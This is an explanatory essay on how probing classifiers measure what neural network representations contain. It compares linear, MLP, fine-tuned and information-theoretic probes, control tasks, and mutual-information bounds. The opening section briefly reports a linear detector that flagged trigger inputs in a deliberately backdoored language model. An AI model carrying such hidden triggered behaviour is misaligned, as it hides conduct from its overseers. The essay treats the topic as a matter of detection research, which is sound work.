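# What fine-tuned and information-theoretic probes measure, compared with linear probes

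## How a probe works and why its accuracy is hard to interpret

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from the activations inside a neural network. Researchers normally train it on labelled examples after the network has been trained, and they treat its score on fresh examples as evidence about what the activations contain. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) dates what may be the first such studies to 2015. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. In one experiment it describes, a linear detector almost perfectly separated inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour in a deliberately backdoored language model from inputs that do not.

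It is hard to tell what a good score shows about the network. The usual score is the accuracy of a linear probe, the simplest kind. Critics have proposed measuring mutual information, description length or usable information instead, and some researchers retrain part of the network rather than keeping it fixed.

### Predicting whether "love" is a noun or a verb

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) use the word "love" as their example in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. It is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", and only the rest of the sentence shows which.

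A network that processes text first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors it receives. A token's vector at a given layer is its *representation* at that layer, and the network that computes it is the *encoder*.

The debate about probes began with three encoders, ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa. ELMo is a 2018 language model with two layers of LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time. It processes each sentence in both directions. BERT is a transformer, in which each token's vector can draw on all the others at once. Its training tasks were predicting masked words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer, on more text, and without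 the sentence-level task.

ELMo also has a bottom layer, below the LSTMs, whose vectors depend only on the word. In that layer, "love" has the same 1,024 numbers in both sentences, so no classifier could use them to tell the noun from the verb. One layer up, the vectors also depend on context, so the two differ. The probe tests whether the difference corresponds to part of speech.

To build it, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the encoder, stores each token's vector h beside its label, and fits a classifier to the pairs. The linear probe of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, has the standard form:

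p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row per label and one column per number in h, and b is a constant for each label, so Wh + b gives every label a score. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials. If one occurrence of "love" gets 2.0 for noun and −0.2 for verb, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. Training adjusts only W and b. With two labels, this amounts to looking for a flat boundary that separates nouns from verbs in the 1,024-dimensional space. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds one or more hidden layers between h and the scores, so its boundary can curve.

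Real studies cover every word in a corpus. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses a version of the Penn Treebank, a hand-tagged collection of newspaper text. This version has 45 part-of-speech tags and about 950,000 training tokens.

### Accuracy, cross-entropy and bits

Accuracy is the share of held-out tokens (tokens the probe did not train on) for which the probe's most probable label is correct. It does not reflect how confident the probe was. Training instead minimises cross-entropy, which does reflect confidence. Cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ p over tokens, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A token contributes 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.15 bits when p is 0.9, and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1.

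Suppose that half the occurrences of "love" in a corpus are nouns and half are verbs. Someone who has to guess the label without seeing the sentence faces the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and that amount of uncertainty is one bit. The general measure is entropy, which for a label T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

with the sum running over the possible labels. A 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since the guesser would seldom be wrong, and a word that is always a noun has an entropy of zero.

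Conditional entropy, H(T | R), is the average uncertainty that remains once the guesser knows the representation R. Suppose, for simplicity, that the representation of "love" takes only two values, equally common. One value goes with the verb 90% of the time, and the other goes with the noun 90% of the time. Either value leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the representation removes the other 0.53 bits, and this reduction, H(T) − H(T | R), is the mutual information between label and representation.

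Entropy and conditional entropy depend only on the language and the encoder, while cross-entropy also depends on the probe. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a probe's cross-entropy equals the conditional entropy plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a penalty that is never negative and grows as the probe's probabilities move further from the true ones. In the toy case, three probes might have the same accuracy, each choosing the right label nine times in ten, but different cross-entropies. A probe that gives its choice a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits, the lowest possible. An overconfident probe that gives 0.99 has 0.68 bits, because its rare mistakes add so much to the total, and an underconfident one that gives 0.7 has 0.64 bits.

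Bits also measure the length of a message, and Voita and Titov build their method on this interpretation. If a sender and a receiver have the same representations and the same probe, the cross-entropy summed over all tokens is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. Without any learning, sending one of K possible labels takes log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for noun versus verb and about 5.5 bits for 45 tags.

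### What can produce a high score

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a comparison. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low. Accuracy on part-of-speech tagging is easy to misread because most words, unlike "love", nearly always take the same tag. In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt gives a sentence that uses "record" once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe that sees only the word itself assigns both the same tag and still gets 75% of the sentence right. The effect is stronger on a full corpus. Voita and Titov's MLP probe reached 93.7% from ELMo's context-free bottom layer and 97.5% from the layer above, so context added less than four points.

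Two results turned this worry into a dispute. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that an LSTM encoder with random weights came within 3 percentage points of the best trained encoder on part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang assigned labels to words at random, and an MLP probe on ELMo still scored 92.8% on them. A probe can therefore score well even when the encoder is untrained or the labels have no linguistic meaning.

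A high score can have more than one explanation. The encoder's training may have arranged its vectors by part of speech, which is usually what the researcher hopes to show. Or the vectors may only preserve the identity of each word, while the probe memorises each word's tag from hundreds of thousands of examples. Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has "just learned the task".

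A probe can also succeed by using something correlated with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy and points out that word identity alone could explain this. That differs from memorising random labels, because the correlation between words and categories is real and will hold on new text. Some findings are statistical accidents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon, recommends routinely running the same analysis on a randomised network. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the easy cases, but it doesn't remove scores that are far above chance yet no better than the randomised network's.

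A linear probe's low score is also ambiguous, because the information may be absent or may be present in a form that no flat boundary can separate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a probe with a nonlinear (radial basis function) kernel recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Frozen, fine-tuned, or trained on the property itself

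All of this assumes an encoder that has only been pretrained, meaning trained for general use on large amounts of text. The researcher freezes its weights and trains only the probe, so the score is based on vectors that the probing task has not changed.

Probing a fine-tuned encoder takes an extra step. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained encoder further on a narrower task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. The researcher fine-tunes the encoder, freezes it again, and then trains a new probe for a different property, such as whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The researcher compares the result with that of the same probe before fine-tuning. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) used this method with only linear probes in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, and concluded that both rises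 and falls in accuracy need careful interpretation. They were studying what fine-tuning does to an encoder and did not propose fine-tuned probes as a better instrument.

To use fine-tuning as a probe, the researcher trains some or all of the encoder's weights along with the classifier to predict the probed property. If the classifier mistakes the verb "love" for a noun, the correction changes the vector for "love" as well as the classifier's boundary. A high score then shows that the encoder could learn the distinction from its pretrained starting point with the examples available, but its original vectors may not have separated nouns from verbs.

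People use "fine-tuned probe" loosely, both for a probe on an encoder fine-tuned for another task and for fine-tuning on the probed property itself. Recent papers use "probe" just as loosely. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for invented names, dates and citations in a language model's answers. Their "linear probes" leave the model frozen, while their "LoRA probes" also train low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the model's weights, in every layer below the classifier. On the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3, the LoRA version raised the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.87 to 0.90. It also needed an extra term in the training loss to limit changes to the language model's original behaviour. A linear probe doesn't need this term because it cannot change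 the model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) explicitly interprets LoRA "not just as fine-tuning, but as a probe".

The label matters mainly to people who want to draw conclusions about the original model, because the 0.90 comes from activations that training the detector has changed. Someone using a hallucination detector just wants it to catch invented citations.

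### Three meanings of "contain"

Belinkov notes that researchers have interpreted good probing scores as showing the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions that all sound like "does the representation contain X?"

Mutual information measures how well an ideal observer, with unlimited data and computation, could recover X from the vector. Pimentel and colleagues hold that probing should estimate it, but it is an undemanding standard. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, consider a function that gives every sentence its own integer. An ideal observer can work back from the integer to the sentence, and from there to the part of speech of "love". The integer therefore has as much mutual information with the label as BERT's representation of the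 sentence does, even though it is useless for any practical purpose.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore prefer to ask whether a specified family of predictors could recover X. The researcher chooses the family in advance, such as all linear probes, and measures how much information about X its best member can extract. By this measure, BERT's vectors do well and the arbitrary integers do badly. The result depends on the family, so the claim "the representation contains part of speech" is incomplete without a specified family. X is *decodable* when a probe from the chosen family succeeds in recovering it.

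The network *uses* X if altering or removing X in the vector would change the network's output. An ordinary probe cannot test this causal claim because, as Belinkov points out, the researcher trains the probe separately from the network, and the probe's score does not depend on the network's own task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that, in a case study on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), models encoded linguistic properties that the task did not require. In synthetic tests, the models encoded such properties well above chance even when those properties occurred in the data as random noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists inferring "the network computes it" from "linearly decodable" as a distinct kind of error that more data would not fix.

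The answers only partly constrain one another. If the network uses the information about X in a vector, an ideal observer could recover some of it from that vector. But a linear probe might still find nothing, because the layers above are nonlinear and can use information that a linear boundary cannot separate. Conversely, being able to decode X from a vector doesn't show that the network uses that information.

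Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Barez and colleagues regard probing as a way to generate hypotheses, which causal tests should follow, and deny that probes alone give a mechanistic understanding of a model. Hewitt thinks causal evidence can be irrelevant. Other people will adapt a pretrained network to tasks its makers never considered, so it is worth knowing what they can easily extract from it, even if the network's current outputs don't depend on that information. He is clearly right for some purposes. If a stranger can recover a speaker's identity from a speech model's activations, there is a privacy problem even if the model never uses that information.

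## Linear probes, control tasks and the choice of probe complexity

Whether a property counts as decodable depends on the family of probes, and researchers have most often defended linear ones. According to Hewitt and Liang, linear probes on intermediate layers appeared independently in language processing and computer vision in 2016. In the computer-vision work, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of several image networks to predict what a picture showed. In the image network ResNet-50, probe error was 99% on the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last.

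This improvement comes from a change in the form of the information, because no layer can add information about the picture. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before, so mutual information with the label can only stay the same or fall. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by printing a photograph of a lion beside the same file in hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a reader can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph.

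### The case for a weak probe

Linear probes look only for flat boundaries, and one reason for this restriction is that the network can use such boundaries with little computation. A typical classifier ends with a linear map and a softmax, so training pushes the final features towards linear separability. Earlier in the network, a neuron typically starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, which is the same operation as one row of the probe's matrix W. A single neuron can therefore extract a feature that lies along one direction, whereas a feature with a curved boundary takes more computation to extract.

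*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) probed PatchTST, a forecasting network, for properties of a time series such as volatility. An MLP probe already reached its maximum score at the embedding, which is only a linear transformation of the input. The linear probe's score rose later, at the feed-forward layers. PatchTST makes its forecasts with a linear output layer, so the linear probe showed where volatility took a form that this layer could use. The MLP probe showed only that the input determines volatility, which was already known.

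A linear probe also has less capacity to learn the task by itself. With 45 tags and ELMo's 1,024-dimensional vectors, it has about 46,000 weights, while an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million. Training a linear probe is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a local optimum worse than the best solution, and a researcher needn't wonder whether a low score came from an unlucky run.

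*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) repeats an objection from earlier work by Saphra and Lopez. Hardly anyone trains a network to make linguistic properties linearly separable in its middle layers, so it may be foolish to expect them to be. That is one more reason not to read much into a linear probe's low score, but it also makes a high score more informative if nothing in training forced the property to be linearly separable.

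### Giving every word a random tag

Small probes can memorise too, and Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much. They start from a labelled corpus and its 45 part-of-speech tags. For each word type (each distinct word, however often it occurs) they draw one tag at random, giving common tags a higher chance so that the overall mix of labels stays similar. Every occurrence of the word then gets that tag, in the training text and the test text alike. For "love is blind" and "they love music", the draw might come out like this:

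| Word type | Real tag | Random tag |
|---|---|---|
| love | noun in one sentence, verb in the other | preposition |
| is | verb | adjective |
| blind | adjective | noun |
| they | pronoun | number |
| music | noun | verb |

The control task tags "they love music" as number, preposition, verb, which follows no rule of grammar. To tag new text correctly, a probe has to identify each word from its vector and output the tag that word had in training. It can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training, which limits the accuracy it can reach.

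The researcher trains the same kind of probe on the same representations twice, once with each set of labels, and compares the results on held-out text:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically, so random tags can't serve as control labels. Hewitt and Liang instead assign each word type one of three arbitrary rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

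A control task can measure a probe's capacity because its random tags are fixed for each word. Most words in the test text also occur in the training text, so a probe can reuse the tags it has memorized. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) instead shuffled three labels across individual examples, and its probes' accuracy fell to 0.332, almost exactly chance. This shuffling can reveal leaks in the evaluation, but it can't measure capacity, because the training labels don't help predict the labels of new examples, so a probe of any size would score at chance.

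Control tasks are meant to detect memorising that carries over to new text. An ordinary test set is enough to catch cruder memorising. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found 591 probes that fitted their training data well, of which 426 failed almost completely on test data. The paper presents this as the problem control tasks exist to detect, but the test scores alone were enough to reveal it.

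### What the control showed on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang obtained these part-of-speech results, in per cent, on ELMo's first LSTM layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

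The MLPs beat the linear probe by only a tenth of a point on the real tags. They lead by more than 20 points on random tags, so their small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorising. The linear probe also memorises, since it scores 71.2% on the random tags.

The bottom two rows show results for probes that compute every score from just ten numbers derived from the vector. Accuracy on the real task barely changes and selectivity rises, which suggests that the usual probes were far larger than necessary. Fewer training examples and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

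On dependency edge prediction, a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 6.6. The one-layer MLP reached 92.3% but did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Even among probes tuned for selectivity, an MLP was the most accurate. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, and that a researcher might reasonably choose an MLP for this task.

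Selectivity also ranks ELMo's layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first LSTM layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM running over ELMo's word vectors. The second layer's accuracy was barely above the untrained LSTM's, but its selectivity was the highest at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained LSTM. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on other information.

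These results are a reason for some caution in taking high selectivity to indicate that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", as Barez and colleagues do. The untrained LSTM's selectivity of 20.6 is higher than any MLP's in the table. ELMo's training had shaped the LSTM's input vectors, which presumably already grouped many nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs. That grouping makes real tags easier to learn than random ones, even without any trained processing of context.

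### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need baselines but object to control tasks. A control task gives a word such as "love" the same tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes context necessary. The best solution is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Maximising selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorising, since learning a language includes learning its words one by one. On their mutual-information view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding it, and the most accurate probe is always the one to use.

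Hewitt and Liang designed the control task for a different purpose, to isolate a probe's ability to memorise. They argue that if a representation preserves its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it, so accuracy alone can't be credited to the representation. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Since the control task is meant to test memorising, it isn't a flaw that a probe that only memorises passes it.

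The complaint about ambiguity is harder to answer. Selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, which may differ from how much it did memorise on the real task. A probe that correctly tags "love" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other is not using a lookup table, even if it also scores well on random tags. A researcher worried about memorising could check accuracy on ambiguous words.

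The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They hypothesised that the MLP combined a cue for plurals with a cue for names, so that its errors reflected its own calculation and misrepresented ELMo's. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP was more accurate overall, so using the weaker probe would lead to more misreadings in total. That reply works if the aim is to find out what can be recovered, but not if the aim is to find out which combinations the network had already made. Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may reveal how the information is structured.

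*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the claim that only the probe can learn a control task. It replaced the separate classifier with a learned prompt, to which the language model itself responds. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task on its own. Hewitt and Liang's own figures support the doubt. The same linear probe scores 75.7% on random tags with the untrained LSTM, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

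Newer work has found limits to word-level controls. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked selectivity while language models were training and found it negative throughout for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies. Those properties depend on the sentence, while the random control labels depend only on the word, which a linear probe can easily identify. The control task is therefore easier than the real one, and negative selectivity doesn't show that the information is missing. Selectivity on both properties rose steadily during training. For predictions about word sequences, the same paper put different sequences in the training and test sets. No memorised label could transfer, so the control score fell below zero and selectivity was higher than the probe's real score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study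 of how models count characters, skips control tasks partly because its test words never occur in training, so memorising them could not help.

Control tasks transfer better when researchers ask what a probe might exploit in their own setting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position cannot explain a probe's advantage over it. All 50 main probes had positive selectivity against the shuffled labels, averaging 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263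 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Selectivity still leaves the researcher to pick a probe. Voita and Titov avoid some of the tuning by measuring description length, while *Pareto Probing* proposes not picking a single probe at all. It argues that pursuing accuracy or simplicity alone leads to absurd results. A researcher who wants only accuracy ends up building the best possible part-of-speech tagger, and one who wants only simplicity ends up preferring one-hot representations (vectors with a single 1 marking which word it is), because word identity is the most useful clue a very simple probe can exploit.

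In this method, the researcher trains many probes of different complexity on each representation and plots their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the researcher compares the frontiers of different representations. If BERT's frontier lies above that of a simpler representation everywhere, probes on BERT are more accurate at every level of complexity. If the frontiers cross, which representation is better depends on how much complexity one allows. The area under a frontier, which the paper calls the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes it in one number over a fixed range of complexity, but the authors advise against reporting that number without the curve.

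Complexity itself has no agreed measure, so they tried several. For linear probes they used the rank of W, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads, and its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values (roughly, the total strength with which it reads them). Training then minimises

cross-entropy loss + λ × nuclear norm of W

and a larger λ forces a simpler probe. These measures can't compare a linear probe with an MLP. For that, the authors shuffled the labels across individual tokens and recorded how accurately each probe could fit its *training* data. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this counts memorising that would never carry over to new text.

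They ran the experiment in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 further probes with up to five hidden layers. On part-of-speech tagging, with complexity measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors and fastText (a method that gives each word one fixed vector) beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In English, one-hot vectors did best with simple probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did best with complex ones.

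Part of the one-hot result may be an artefact. In these experiments each word starts with a random vector that training adjusts along with the probe, while BERT's vectors stay fixed. The penalty covers only W, so training can encode part of the task in the word vectors without increasing the penalty. The paper instead concludes that the task is too easy. A dictionary of training labels tags 86% of English test words correctly.

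They therefore turned to full dependency parsing, in which the probe must recover the grammatical tree of a whole sentence. With shuffled-label complexity, BERT's hypervolume was higher than fastText's in English (0.57 to 0.40), Finnish (0.51 to 0.38), Basque (0.45 to 0.35) and Turkish (0.39 to 0.35). FastText was slightly ahead only in Marathi (0.27 to 0.25). Changing the task separated contextual from context-free vectors more than any of the complexity measures had on part of speech.

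### Linear and MLP probes on large language models

Much of the recent work keeps the simpler practice of running a linear probe and an MLP side by side. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained both on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of its answer, to predict whether it would solve the problem. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on a set of competition problems called MATH, and counted a problem as solved when the majority of five attempts gave the right answer. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.838 for the linear probe and 0.834 for the MLP. A classifier using only weighted counts of the words in the problem got 0.771, and one using only the problem's length got 0.70.

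The near-tie suggests that a linear map can recover the signal the probes found. But word counts account for about four-fifths of the linear probe's margin over chance, so much of the information about success in the activations is also in the wording of the question.

When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, the average AUROC was 0.76 for the MLP and 0.64 for the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes the signal less linear, but their results by benchmark don't support this. The linear probe scored higher on MATH (0.855 to 0.823) and on the easier GSM8K (0.680 to 0.610). The MLP's higher average came entirely from AIME, a competition test where it scored 0.858 and the linear probe scored 0.375. AIME had 30 questions and the model got all but one or two right, so both scores there depend on where each probe ranked one or two failures.

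Other comparisons find small differences:

- Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, probed six models for the misconception behind a wrong answer in school mathematics. The MLP's score minus the linear probe's ranged from −0.024 to +0.012 in macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. On a related task, identifying the concept a question tests, the MLP always led, by 0.007 to 0.032.
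- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) probed four models for the truth of medical statements. MLPs gained 0.037 AUROC on average on facts absent from training, but in an earlier evaluation only one of 16 conditions showed a gain with non-overlapping confidence intervals.
- *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing its conclusions about which model did better or how accuracy varied across layers.

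The amount of data complicates the first of these. Kavuri and colleagues had 565 examples of misconceptions and 15,384 of concepts. An MLP has many more weights to fit than a linear probe, so it could miss a small nonlinear component in the smaller set.

When an MLP probe outperforms a linear probe, its score also needs to be compared with a baseline. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, for spatial relations such as which object is above another. In an early layer, the MLP scored higher than the linear probe, with 0.214 on the paper's measure. The same MLP scored 0.218 when given only a list of the words in the caption. CLIP's early layers are still close to the individual words, so the MLP probably worked out the relation from those words rather than decoding a relation that CLIP had already computed.

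Two 2026 papers reach opposite conclusions about detecting false answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared factual with hallucinated answers in three models and three datasets. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and found that detection fell to chance without the direction between the two averages. That direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.834. A regularised linear probe using every dimension reached 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs.

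Most of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 seems to come from correlations among roughly 4,000 dimensions, which are hard to estimate from limited data. A linear method with a stabilised estimate of these correlations scored 0.920. Lee and colleagues infer that complicated probes often appear to find nonlinear structure when a linear probe only needed better regularisation. They limit this claim to their set-up, which uses paired factual and hallucinated examples.

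*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation and found it insufficient. Their MLP beat the best linear probe on all three models, with AUROCs of 0.759 against 0.711, 0.687 against 0.610 and 0.732 against 0.632. They fitted the linear method to between 643,000 and 1.22 million examples, enough to estimate the correlations well. For two models, this closed 41% and 25% of the gap that remained when the method was fitted to 20,000 examples, and stabilising the estimate then added almost nothing. The MLP also led in five of six tests on question sets it had not trained on. In the sixth, the simplest linear probe beat it by 0.672 to 0.573.

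This is not strong evidence that correctness is encoded nonlinearly, because the probes did not predict correctness itself. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and had the probe predict whether that word *agreed* with the facts. They did this to stop probes exploiting clues such as answer length, since a long answer now goes with agreement as often as with disagreement. But suppose the activations encode "this answer is correct" along one direction and "the last word is True" along another. The four combinations then sit at the corners of a square, with the two kinds of agreement at opposite corners, so no straight line separates agreement from disagreement. An MLP can separate them by combining the two directions, and Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be doing so. The linear probes still scored well above 0.5, which suggests that the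 models had already computed agreement at least partly.

Othello-GPT is a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers at first needed a nonlinear probe to recover whether each square held a black or a white piece from its activations. Neel Nanda then got a linear probe to work by training it to predict whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. The network had linearly encoded ownership, which is simpler than colour. Colour depends on both ownership and whose turn it is, much as agreement depends on both correctness and the appended word. The equivalent test for factual correctness would keep the appended word and compare how well linear and MLP probes predict correctness instead of agreement.

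## Mutual information and the argument for the strongest probe

Researchers who compare linear and MLP probes assume they should limit the probe's size, or at least report it. Pimentel and colleagues reject such limits because they want probing to estimate mutual information. The same mathematics led them to conclude that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text.

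### How a probe's loss bounds mutual information

Of the two terms in the mutual information, I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R), a researcher can estimate H(T) by counting the tags in a corpus. H(T | R) is harder, because it depends on p(t | r), the true probability of each tag t given each vector r, and nobody knows those probabilities. A trained probe supplies its own probabilities, q(t | r). With E standing for the average over tokens, the probe's cross-entropy is

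H_q(T | R) = −E[log₂ q(t | r)]

Multiplying and dividing by p(t | r) inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

H_q(T | R) = −E[log₂ p(t | r)] + E[log₂ (p(t | r) / q(t | r))] = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A researcher can measure the right-hand side, which falls short of the true mutual information by exactly the divergence. A probe with more accurate probabilities therefore gives a tighter bound.

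In the toy case of "love", H(T) is one bit, so the three probes' cross-entropies of 0.47, 0.64 and 0.68 bits give mutual information estimates of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.32 bits. All three probes use the same vectors, and only the first estimate is correct.

The inequality strictly holds only for averages over the whole language. Researchers have only a finite test set, so a reported figure can be slightly above the true value by chance.

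### The case for using the best probe available

The argument of Pimentel and colleagues has three premises:

1. Probing is an attempt to find out how much a representation tells us about a property, and mutual information is the natural measure of that.
2. Every probe underestimates the mutual information, by an amount equal to its divergence from the true probabilities.
3. Of two probes on the same representation, the one with the lower cross-entropy has the smaller divergence, so its estimate is closer.

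It follows that a researcher should always use the best-performing probe, even if it is complex. The best-performing probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text, which isn't always the most accurate or the largest. A large probe that overfits a small corpus has a high cross-entropy on new text and gives a poor bound, although the paper has a paragraph headed "Bigger Probes are Better". For each estimate, the authors trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

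Premises 2 and 3 are mathematics, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject premise 1. The paper's second result gives a strong reason to do so.

### Why BERT has exactly as much information as the sentence

The second result rests on the data-processing inequality. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

This is the general form of the rule that no layer of a network can add information about its input. Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) the vectors that BERT computes from it. Suppose that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors. Then some function BERT⁻¹ maps the vectors back to the sentence, and applying the inequality twice gives

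I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first step holds because BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, and the second because the inverse function takes only those vectors as input. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all the quantities in it are equal. The argument requires only that the inverse exist, even if it is an infinite lookup table that no one could build.

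Pimentel and colleagues assume something slightly stronger, that each *token's* vector is unique across all sentences and positions. A single vector for "love" then identifies the whole sentence around it. They call the assumption mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real-valued vectors, so two tokens would be extremely unlikely to have exactly the same vector.

### Do different sentences really get different vectors?

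That is a plausibility argument, since BERT does not draw its vectors at random. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, decoder-only transformers give different prompts different vectors at the last token. Most current chatbots are built on these transformers, but BERT is a different kind of model.

Their proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of giving both prompts the same vector. They then show that gradient descent can't move a region of weights with volume into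 the set where the vectors are equal, so training preserves the result.

They also looked for collisions directly and found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of final-layer vectors was 0.62 apart, against a collision threshold of one millionth. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and again found no collisions in more than 343 billion pairs per model.

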